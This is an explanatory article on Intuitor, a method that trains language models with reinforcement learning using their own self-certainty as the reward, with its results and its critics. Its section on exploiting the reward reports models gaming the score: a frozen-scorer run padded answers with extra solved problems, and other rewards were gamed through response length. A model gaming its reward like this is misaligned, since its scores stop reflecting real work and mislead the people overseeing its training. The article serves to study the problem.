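# Intuitor: training language models to reason with their own self-certainty as the reward

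## How Intuitor turns a model's confidence into a reward

Intuitor trains large language models to reason better without using any correct answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues introduced it in May 2025 in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. Intuitor is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Such training usually rewards correct mathematical solutions and computer programs. Intuitor instead rewards responses that the model wrote with high confidence, which is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Zhao, Kang and colleagues report that this works as well in mathematics as training on correct answers and transfers better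 to code. Other researchers have questioned what the gains consist of and whether they last.

### Rewards with and without an answer key

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws the next token from that distribution. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy, and they call a response sampled from it during training a rollout.

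In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each rollout and typically awards 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms of this check. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a known solution. For code, it compiles the model's code and runs it against tests. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with RLVR.

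The checking is automatic, but somebody has to supply a reference answer for every new mathematics problem, and a test suite and a safe place to run the program for every programming task. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, a framework for cutting the labelling costs of RLVR, add that the checkers make mistakes and that specialised fields need scarce experts to write the answers. An essay or an open-ended question may have no single answer to check against.

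Zhao and colleagues propose to take the reward from the model instead. They call the approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF) and state its objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(q)}\Big[\,u(q,o)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(o|q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o|q)\big]\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training and $u(q,o)$ the reward. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The term containing it, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before training, and the weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. RLVR has the same objective, except that a checker supplies the reward. RLIF therefore still needs problems, but not their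 solutions. Zhao and colleagues also envision eventually using it for models whose work people can no longer easily evaluate.

All of this depends on finding a $u$ that goes up when responses get better.

### Self-certainty

Intuitor's score comes from a paper published a few months earlier, *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025). That paper addressed a different problem, how to choose which of N sampled answers to a question a system should return. The usual solution is a reward model, a separate network that grades answers and may need to be as large as the model it grades. Kang, Zhao and Song, who all later co-wrote the Intuitor paper, instead tried to grade answers using the probabilities that a model already computes as it writes.

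They started from the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely and the model has no idea what comes next. The further a next-token distribution lies from uniform, they reasoned, the more confident the model. Self-certainty is the average of that distance over the tokens of a response:

$$\text{Self-certainty}(o|q)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p(\cdot|q,o_{<i})\big)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\mathcal V|}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\;p(j|q,o_{<i})\big)$$

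In this formula, $|o|$ is the length of the response, $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary, $U$ is the uniform distribution over it, and $p(j|q,o_{<i})$ is the probability of token $j$ given the prompt and everything written so far. The inner sum runs over the entire vocabulary, including tokens the model did not write. The score is zero if every distribution is uniform, and it has no upper limit.

Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with several other measures, including entropy and perplexity (which uses only the probabilities of the tokens actually written). They drew 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a benchmark newer than the model, and used each measure to select one answer from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Only the answers selected by self-certainty kept improving up to 64. Results for the other measures levelled off or got worse after 16. Most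 of the other measures also gave higher scores to longer answers, whereas length had little effect on self-certainty. Kang and colleagues inferred that a model could not raise its self-certainty score by padding its answers, but Intuitor's experiments with a frozen scorer later qualified that conclusion.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, correct answers had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Picking the most self-certain of 64 answers gave 56.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.1 per cent for taking the first usable answer and 63.4 per cent for a plain majority vote among the same 64. Self-certainty is therefore some evidence of correctness, but weaker evidence than agreement between answers when a question has a unique answer. Kang and colleagues warned that samples with spuriously high scores can make it unreliable. They also suggested using self-certainty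 in reinforcement learning.

Zhao and colleagues took up the suggestion, reasoning that language models tend to be less confident when a task is unfamiliar or they lack the relevant knowledge, and that high confidence often accompanies a correct answer. They also describe how rewarding confidence might improve the reasoning itself. A model that writes out more intermediate steps may be more confident in its final answer, and training would then favour writing out those steps.

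The observation about unfamiliar tasks compares different questions, however, while Intuitor ranks several responses to the same question. The method therefore depends on the more confident of two responses to a question usually being the better one. The best-of-N results suggest that this relationship exists but is weak, at least for one instruction-trained Llama model. In their survey, Yang and colleagues make the general point that a certainty reward is only as useful as the statistical relationship between confidence and correctness.

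### How it differs from entropy

The more familiar measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, which is low when a distribution concentrates on few tokens. Several methods reward a model for low entropy. As Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues point out in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), negative entropy, like self-certainty, is a KL divergence from uniform (up to a constant), but with the two distributions in the opposite order. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order matters a good deal, as an example with a vocabulary of four tokens can show.

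| Next-token distribution | Self-certainty | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked: (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| Split: (0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 3.57 | 0.70 |

The peaked distribution is much more certain when measured by entropy, which agrees with common sense because one token is nearly sure to come next. The split distribution has the higher self-certainty, even though it makes two tokens about equally likely, such as a plus and a minus sign in a line of algebra.

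The two measures differ because they weight tokens differently. Entropy weights the logarithm of each token's probability by that same probability, so tokens that almost never occur hardly count. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, one quarter here, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. In the split distribution, the two rare tokens add about 3.91 to the score, and the two likely ones subtract about 0.35. If the rare tokens became ten times rarer, at 0.00001 each, self-certainty would rise from 3.57 to 4.72, even though the two likely tokens would still be equally probable. Entropy would barely move, from 0.695 to 0.693.

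Real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, of which only a handful are plausible at any position. Self-certainty therefore depends almost entirely on how improbable the model considers the implausible tokens, and little on how it divides probability among the plausible ones. Self-certainty and entropy can still change together during training, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch*, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding self-certainty also lowers entropy.

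It is unsettled whether self-certainty or negative entropy makes the better reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on negative entropy, the model produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates. It is a base model (one that has only been pretrained) and already tended to repeat itself, and low entropy often accompanies repetitive loops. The larger Qwen2.5-3B reached a similar peak with both rewards, but then declined steadily under negative entropy while Intuitor held its level. Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose own method rewards low entropy, found the opposite ranking with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruct model (one trained further to follow instructions). Their method averaged 57.7 per cent over five benchmarks and Intuitor 55.5 per cent, with the widest gap on a set of only 30 competition problems. Each team's comparison favours its own reward, but both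 results may well be right, since an instruct model is less likely to start out with the repetition that makes negative entropy risky.

### One training step

Intuitor uses self-certainty as the reward in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO scores several responses to the same prompt relative to each other, so it doesn't need the second network that older algorithms train to predict the reward. When researchers list "GRPO" as a baseline, they mean GRPO with rewards for correct answers, which differs from Intuitor only in the reward.

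In the main experiments a step begins with 128 problems from the MATH training set, which has 7,500. The current policy samples seven responses to each problem, 896 in all, and each response receives its self-certainty $u_i$ as a reward. GRPO then converts rewards into advantages. The advantage of a response is its distance above or below the average of its group, in standard deviations:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{u_i-\mathrm{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}{\mathrm{std}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}$$

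Suppose a group has four responses, A to D, with self-certainties of 20, 21, 22 and 25. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is about 1.87. The table compares the resulting advantages with those that correct-answer rewards would give in two cases.

| Response | Self-certainty | Advantage, Intuitor | Advantage, correct-answer reward: all four wrong | Advantage, correct-answer reward: only A right |
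|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −1.07 | 0 | 1.73 |
| B | 21 | −0.53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 22 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 25 | 1.60 | 0 | −0.58 |

A correct-answer reward gives no update if all four responses are wrong or all four are right, because every response gets the same reward. Yang and colleagues, in *DE-Venus*, count such questions among the drawbacks of RLVR, because the model uses computation on them and learns nothing. When all four are wrong, Intuitor still gives an update, which makes D, the most confident wrong answer, more likely. If only A is right, a correct-answer reward promotes A, but Intuitor demotes it more strongly than any other response.

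Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a slight difference in confidence change the model as much as a large one. Self-certainties of 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.5 would produce the same four advantages. Because continuous scores almost never tie, practically every group yields an update, whether or not the differences within it mean anything.

The last part of the step changes the model. For token $t$ of response $i$, GRPO maximises

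$$\min\big[c_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(c_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big]-\beta\,\mathbb D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over tokens and responses. The ratio $c_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, for instance, the objective rewards raising the probability of a token in response D until it is 1.2 times what it was, and offers nothing for going further. For a token in response A the limit lies at 0.8 times. All the tokens of a response share a single advantage, so a mistaken line in a confident response gains as much as the sound lines around it.

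The KL penalty matters more here than in RLVR, where an external answer key also constrains the policy. Zhao and colleagues describe the penalty as a critical safeguard against degeneration. They set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.005 for training on mathematics and 0.01 for training on programming, and found that changing it had little effect on mathematics scores but a large effect on code scores.

This update uses self-certainty only to weight responses the model has already written. Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the parameters to increase self-certainty directly, without sampling competing responses or computing advantages. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because the model could raise its score without getting better at solving problems. In Intuitor, the updated model writes and scores the next batch of responses, which was more stable in their tests than scoring with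 a frozen copy of the starting model.

### Contemporaries

Intuitor was one of several methods from the spring of 2025 that trained models to reason without labels. In April, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) published EMPO in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. EMPO clusters the responses to a question by meaning and rewards each response by its cluster's share of the group. To reduce the risk that a model would settle on confident but wrong answers, the researchers left out questions on which the responses agreed too much or too little. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained on the unlabelled test questions themselves, with a majority-voting reward of 1 for matching the most common answer among the model's own rollouts and 0 otherwise. In May, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published EM-RL in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*,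 and Prabhudesai and colleagues published RENT. Both methods use negative entropy as the only reward. The name RLIF comes from the Intuitor paper, but in *No Free Lunch*, from June 2025, Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to EMPO. EMPO and TTRL need a way to tell whether two answers match, while Intuitor, EM-RL and RENT need only the model's probabilities, which in principle lets them score any kind of response.

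## The authors' case: results on mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues argue that pretrained models have more reasoning ability than their ordinary output shows, and that rewarding confidence is enough to bring it out. In the thread announcing the paper, lead author Zhao said the idea came from exams, where people are often more accurate on questions they feel confident about.

There is also reason to expect Intuitor to have some advantages over a correct-answer reward, which depends only on the final answer. Self-certainty is measured over every token, so it also rewards the model's working. If this leads the model to write out its steps, as Zhao and colleagues expect, the habit should help with programming as much as with algebra. Intuitor should then do about as well as GRPO on the subject it trains on, and better on others. Good results would also strengthen the case for using it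 where nobody can check the answers.

### The main experiment

The main experiment used two base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained each for 58 steps, about one pass through the MATH training set, with 128 problems per step and seven rollouts per problem. They trained a second copy of each model with GRPO under the same settings. They tested the models with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so each question got a single answer without random sampling.

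Two of the tests cover mathematics: GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH test set. Two others involve code, which neither copy was trained on in this experiment. In LiveCodeBench, the model writes programs to solve competition problems. In CRUXEval-O, it is given a short Python function and an input, and has to work out the output.

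### Mathematics

The table gives accuracy in per cent. It includes later runs on larger models and on two non-Qwen models, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo.

| Model | GSM8K: before | GRPO | Intuitor | MATH500: before | GRPO | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 74.7 | 71.1 | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
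| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 69.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

Zhao and colleagues write in the abstract that Intuitor "matches" GRPO in mathematics, but in the body of the paper they write that it does slightly worse overall. On the 3B model, it achieved about three-quarters of GRPO's improvement on both MATH500 and GSM8K. Chance could easily explain the 2.4-point gap on MATH500, because an accuracy of 62 per cent on 500 problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.62\times0.38/500}$, or about 2.2 points. The 3.4-point gap on GSM8K is harder to explain by chance, because that test has 1,319 problems and the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.5 points if their errors are independent. GRPO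 also leads on both tests at 1.5B.

The claim that Intuitor matches GRPO is fair for the larger models. The two methods tie on MATH500 at 7B, Intuitor is slightly ahead on both tests at 14B, and the OLMo results are almost identical. OLMo is a useful test case because its training data are public, so researchers can check whether it had already seen the test questions. Zhao and colleagues also trained the newer Qwen3-14B with Intuitor, which raised its MATH500 score from 79.4 to 83.4 per cent, but they list no GRPO run for comparison.

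Intuitor learned faster at the start. After ten steps, the 3B model had reached 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and 61.8 per cent on MATH500, against 75.8 and 59.6 with GRPO. The 1.5B model had reached 15.2 and 36.8 per cent, against 8.1 and 29.6. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a continuous score for the whole response guides early learning better than a right-or-wrong score. GRPO also learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong, and such groups are common when a model is weak. The 1.5B model started at 9 per cent accuracy on MATH500. If each attempt had that chance of success, all seven attempts in a group would fail about half the time ($0.91^7\approx0.52$).

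Intuitor lost its lead over GRPO on the 3B model. GRPO kept improving until the end of training, while Intuitor finished slightly below its scores from step 10. All of Intuitor's measured gains in mathematics on this model therefore came from the first 1,280 problems.

Doubling the number of rollouts per problem to 14 raised the 3B Intuitor model's scores to 81.4 per cent on GSM8K and 64.4 per cent on MATH500, where GRPO scored 63.6. Larger groups of rollouts give a less noisy average for judging each response. But the GRPO model had only seven rollouts per problem and might also have improved with more, so this run is weak evidence that Intuitor can outperform GRPO.

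Majority voting, which also needs no answer key, did better than Intuitor in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model with a majority-voting reward, as in TTRL, and it scored 82.0 per cent on GSM8K and 63.6 per cent on MATH500, practically the same as GRPO. On these numbers, majority voting would be the better choice if the only aim were to save the cost of labelling mathematics problems. Intuitor is more promising for tasks where answers are hard to compare, and for transfer to other subjects.

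They also tried rewarding both confidence and correct answers. Averaging the Intuitor and GRPO advantages gave 81.7 and 63.2 per cent, no better than GRPO alone, but using Intuitor as a warm-up before GRPO worked better.

### Code

The most striking results come from testing the mathematics-trained 3B model on code. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent with Intuitor and fell to 8.5 with GRPO. On CRUXEval-O it rose from 23.6 to 41.6 per cent with Intuitor and to 34.1 with GRPO. The paper's headline figures are relative gains over the untrained model:

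$$\frac{15.3-9.3}{9.3}\approx 65\%\qquad\qquad\frac{41.6-23.6}{23.6}\approx 76\%$$

GRPO's relative gain on CRUXEval-O was 44 per cent. In absolute terms, Intuitor gained 6 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 18 on CRUXEval-O. The LiveCodeBench gain looks large as a percentage because the model initially solved fewer than one problem in ten.

| Model | LiveCodeBench: before | GRPO | Intuitor | CRUXEval-O: before | GRPO | Intuitor |
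|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 49.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 21.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, Intuitor clearly beats GRPO only on the two smallest Qwen models. GRPO is a point ahead at 7B, and the two methods are within a point of each other on the other three models. Intuitor's advantage is more consistent on CRUXEval-O, where it leads by about 3 to 4 points on the 7B, 14B and Llama models. GRPO leads at 1.5B, and Intuitor has no advantage on OLMo, which both methods made slightly worse.

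The 3B result on LiveCodeBench also depends on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Intuitor run with four values:

| $\beta$ | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.9 | 59.8 | 8.1 | 39.0 |
| 0.0001 | 79.3 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 36.4 |
| 0.005 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| 0.01 | 80.3 | 61.8 | 13.0 | 39.4 |

With no penalty or a very small one, the model scores lower on LiveCodeBench than it did before training, and its advantage over GRPO almost disappears. Its CRUXEval-O score stays above GRPO's 34.1 per cent at every penalty tested. Zhao and colleagues varied $\beta$ only for Intuitor, so GRPO's poor LiveCodeBench score at 3B might also improve with a different $\beta$.

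Zhao and colleagues have made their claims about transfer more modest. In their abstract for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they credited Intuitor with "superior generalization" to tasks such as code generation, but they changed "superior" to "better" in the ICLR version. The conclusion of the full paper more cautiously describes the generalisation as "competitive, sometimes better", which fits the results for the six models best. Both abstracts make the same claim that Intuitor matches GRPO in mathematics.

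Zhao and colleagues think that training on mathematics without answers improves code because the model learns to explain its work to itself. Part of their evidence is the length and form of its responses. The 3B model wrote considerably longer solutions under Intuitor than under GRPO. On CRUXEval-O, where the prompt asks for the reasoning and answer in a JSON block, Intuitor models often reasoned in free text before filling in the block. On LiveCodeBench, they tended to plan in words before programming, whereas GRPO models usually went straight to code and in some sample outputs wrote no program.

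The timing of the gains also fits. LiveCodeBench accuracy began to rise later than MATH500 accuracy and kept rising after MATH500 accuracy had levelled off, so the later training steps were still changing the model.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the 3B model directly on 3,200 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, without test cases. They examined its output on ten LiveCodeBench questions at successive stages of training. The model first learned to produce valid programs and later added reasoning before them. Ten questions are too few to measure the effect, but the outputs suggest that some of the early gain came from writing code that runs.

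This model scored 15.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench and 41.1 on CRUXEval-O, nearly the same as the model trained on mathematics. It also improved in mathematics, from 67.3 to 74.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 54.4 to 57.2 on MATH500. Since training on either subject improved both, the model probably learned a general way of responding and little new about programming. Further Intuitor training on MATH raised its GSM8K and MATH500 scores to 80.8 and 64.4 per cent. These were higher than the scores of the model trained on MATH alone, but took nearly twice as many training steps.

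Two broader tests gave mixed results. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4.1 to compare responses to everyday instructions, and corrects for the advantage of longer responses. Intuitor beat GRPO on this test with every model except Llama. The gap was largest at 7B, where Intuitor's win rate was 12.8 per cent and GRPO's was 8.5. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Intuitor raised the 3B model's score only from 37.7 to 37.9 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 40.3.

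### Can the model exploit the reward?

A model rewarded for its own self-certainty could learn to raise that score without giving better answers. Zhao and colleagues tested for this by comparing two ways of scoring responses. In one run, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the self-certainty of every response. In the other, as in standard Intuitor, the policy being trained computed it, so the scorer changed with every update. Both runs used 224 responses per update, a quarter of the usual number.

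Around the hundredth update, the model with the frozen scorer began following its answers with another problem that it had already solved. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The added text raised the score because self-certainty is an average over tokens. If an answer of 300 tokens averages 20 and the model adds 300 tokens of easy, familiar text that average 26, the score for the whole response rises to 23, although the answer is the same. Kang and colleagues had found that length hardly affected self-certainty, but they compared ordinary answers, and training can produce additions that ordinary answers do not contain.

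The run with the updated scorer remained stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a reward that changes with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation. They also tested on MATH500 whether self-certainty still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones after training. The Intuitor model was more confident overall than the untrained model, but its self-certainty separated correct and incorrect answers better than that of either the untrained model or the GRPO model. This is good evidence that the model in the main experiment had not simply learned to be confident about everything.

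The choice of reward also mattered. Negative entropy had led to repetition at 1.5B and a slow decline at 3B. Zhao and colleagues also tried the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum of one negative number per token. Every extra token lowers this sum, and the 3B model soon collapsed into very short responses. Dividing by the number of tokens removed that bias, but the 1.5B model then raised its score by writing longer and longer responses, and training became unstable. As a control, they randomly assigned a reward of 0 or 1 to each of the 3B model's responses. Its performance deteriorated badly, so the gains depend on the reward and not only on GRPO's updates.

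Intuitor rewards a response only for being more confident than other responses to the same question. Zhao and colleagues believe this limits the incentive to inflate the score, and that this is why Intuitor avoided the collapse that followed when they maximised self-certainty directly.

The authors also tracked how much correctness varied among the rollouts for each problem. This variation fell to a similar level under Intuitor and GRPO, although one might expect a confidence reward to make a model's answers to a question more uniform.

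### Reported failures

Updating the scorer along with the policy was not enough to keep the larger models stable. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, much like the trick that the 3B model learned with a frozen scorer. Under the original recipe, this habit grew stronger during training and the model's behaviour collapsed early. Zhao and colleagues stabilised training by simplifying the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each problem), lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem. They describe these settings as an untuned first attempt, so Intuitor may be able to do better than its 7B and 14B results.

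The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered on its own. At $3\times10^{-6}$ the 7B model improved briefly and then got worse, while at $1\times10^{-6}$ it trained steadily. Zhao and colleagues explain that self-certainty is a weaker signal than a correct answer, because the response the model prefers may be wrong. They say this can make Intuitor more sensitive to its settings.

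The questions also have to suit the model. Intuitor improved the instruct version of Llama-3.2-3B, but the authors report that it failed on the base version. If a model cannot solve its training questions, it may become more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering, and drift towards repetitive or degenerate output. They add that this usually lowers benchmark accuracy only slightly and that models recover quickly on more suitable data. The need for suitable questions is still awkward for a method meant for tasks without answer keys, because without answers it is hard to know which questions a model can solve.

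The paper also gives conflicting settings for the main experiment. The main text gives $\beta$ as 0.005 for mathematics, and learning rates of $3\times10^{-5}$ for mathematics and $1\times10^{-5}$ for code. The appendix lists values ten times smaller for all three. The main text is probably right about $\beta$, because the run with 0.005 in the comparison of penalties has exactly the headline scores. The appendix's learning rates are more plausible, because $3\times10^{-6}$ was already too high for the 7B model. The discrepancy in $\beta$ matters most for LiveCodeBench. The appendix's value of 0.0005 lies between a setting that scored 9.0 per cent and one that scored 15.3, so someone who used it to repeat the experiment could miss the paper's best-known result on code.

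## Whether the gains are better reasoning or a sharper version of what the model already prefers

Intuitor's critics agree with Zhao and colleagues that the reasoning ability was there before training, but argue that the test scores overstate the improvement. They attribute part of the gain to learning the answer format the test requires, and much of the rest to sharpening, in which training shifts probability towards responses that were already likely. Sharpening helps when the model's most likely answer is right, but otherwise makes the model more likely to repeat a wrong one.

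### Better answers or better formatting

Zhang and colleagues tested this most directly in *No Free Lunch*, training several Qwen models on the MATH training set with self-certainty and with two entropy-based rewards. Their set-up was close to Intuitor's, with 128 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem, a $\beta$ of 0.005 and the Intuitor paper's prompt. The table shows MATH500 accuracy (%) for the self-certainty runs.

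| Model | Before | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

Qwen2.5-3B gained for about 20 steps and then fell below its starting point. Its instruct version got worse from the start. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its heavy pretraining on mathematics. In the Intuitor paper, however, Qwen2.5-3B still scored 61.2 per cent after 58 steps, so the decline must depend partly on something other than the reward.

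The critics' best evidence is a count of Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH500. A response is in the wrong format if its final answer isn't in the required box.

| Response | Before | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |
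| **All right answers** | **291** | **289** | **261** |

Badly formatted responses fell from 67 to 3 by step 20, while right answers in any format went from 291 to 289. The benchmark score rose because it counts only right answers in the right format, and there were 28 more of those. These totals don't show whether the model solved some new problems and began failing others, but there was no net gain. By step 40 it was solving fewer problems. Zhang and colleagues state that 235 answers were right at that point, but the cells in their table add up to 261, which matches the accuracy they report. They appear to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.

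They explain the rise and fall as the model going from too little confidence to too much. Asked for the remainder of a long polynomial division, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, $-13x+3$, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training with an entropy reward, it gave the same answer briefly and in the box. After 80 steps, it made an addition error and answered $-5x+3$.

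Zhang and colleagues counted how often 14 words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", appeared in the model's output. In the self-certainty run on Qwen2.5-3B, their frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.004 by step 20 and was 0.003 at step 80. Most of the drop came while accuracy was rising. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency barely changed after step 20, while MATH500 accuracy fell by another five points. This timing gives little support to the idea that losing these words caused the later decline in accuracy.

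Zhang and colleagues also asked why instruct models gain so little. They suspected that these models start with too little policy entropy, the average uncertainty of their next-token distributions. To test this, they blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruct version:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained each blend with self-certainty. The base model (entropy 0.812) improved markedly, and so did blends with up to 15 per cent of the instruct model (entropy 0.489 at 15 per cent). The 20 per cent blend (0.436) and the pure instruct model (0.377) showed little or no gain. The result fits their explanation, but it fits the formatting explanation equally well, because blending in an instruct model also improves formatting.

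### What the entropy proof covers

The overconfidence account relies on the proof by Zhang and colleagues that rewarding self-certainty lowers entropy. They use a simplified model in which every token $a$ in every context has its own adjustable score $\theta_a$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $\pi(a)$. Differentiating self-certainty with respect to one score gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi)}{\partial\theta_a}=\pi(a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}$$

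A step in this direction raises the score of every token that is more probable than average and lowers all the others. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\pi(a)\big)\le 0$$

The covariance cannot be negative, because a larger probability always has a larger logarithm. Entropy therefore falls or stays the same.

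This proof differentiates the reward itself. Intuitor uses the reward only to weight sampled responses, so its update can be completely different. For example, if every response is one token long, all responses in a group get the same score, because self-certainty at a position depends on the whole distribution there and not on which token the model draws. Their advantages are then zero and Intuitor changes nothing, whereas the update in the proof would still sharpen the distribution.

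In a longer response, choosing a token affects the reward only through the distributions that follow it. If a token with probability 0.2 leads to more confident text than the alternative, which has probability 0.8, Intuitor makes the rarer token more likely, and entropy at that position rises. The proof applies to the direct optimisation that Zhao and colleagues tried, which collapsed. The evidence for Intuitor itself is empirical. Entropy fell steadily in Zhang and colleagues' runs with all three rewards.

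### The sharpening theorem

A more general argument comes from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the majority-voting reward. The policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales the total to one. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the responses, its share at the optimum is

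$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

With a share of 0.40 and a $\beta$ of 1, the numerator is $0.40\times2.718\approx1.09$, and the new share is $1.09/(1.09+0.60)\approx0.64$. An actual update moves only part of the way to 0.64. He and colleagues then use the updated policy as the reference model for the next step. If every step reached its optimum, the share would rise from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93, and continue towards 1.

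They prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every step makes at least a minimum amount of progress. The proof does not depend on whether the answer is correct. They also trained on four MATH500 problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts each. The majority answers started with shares of 7 to 15 per cent, and all exceeded 98 per cent by step 50.

The majority share converges to 1 only if the reference model is renewed at each step. Intuitor normally keeps its reference model fixed, so the optimum in the example stays at 0.64 however long training lasts. But a fixed reference gives little protection at the small values of $\beta$ used in practice. At $\beta = 0.005$, the multiplier is $e^{200}$ and the optimal majority share is practically 1.

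The theorem covers only majority voting, though He and colleagues sketch an extension to rewards that always score a more probable response above a less probable one. Self-certainty doesn't meet this condition, because a response can contain improbable tokens even when the model's next-token distributions are very peaked. They acknowledge that sharpening under self-certainty "requires separate analysis".

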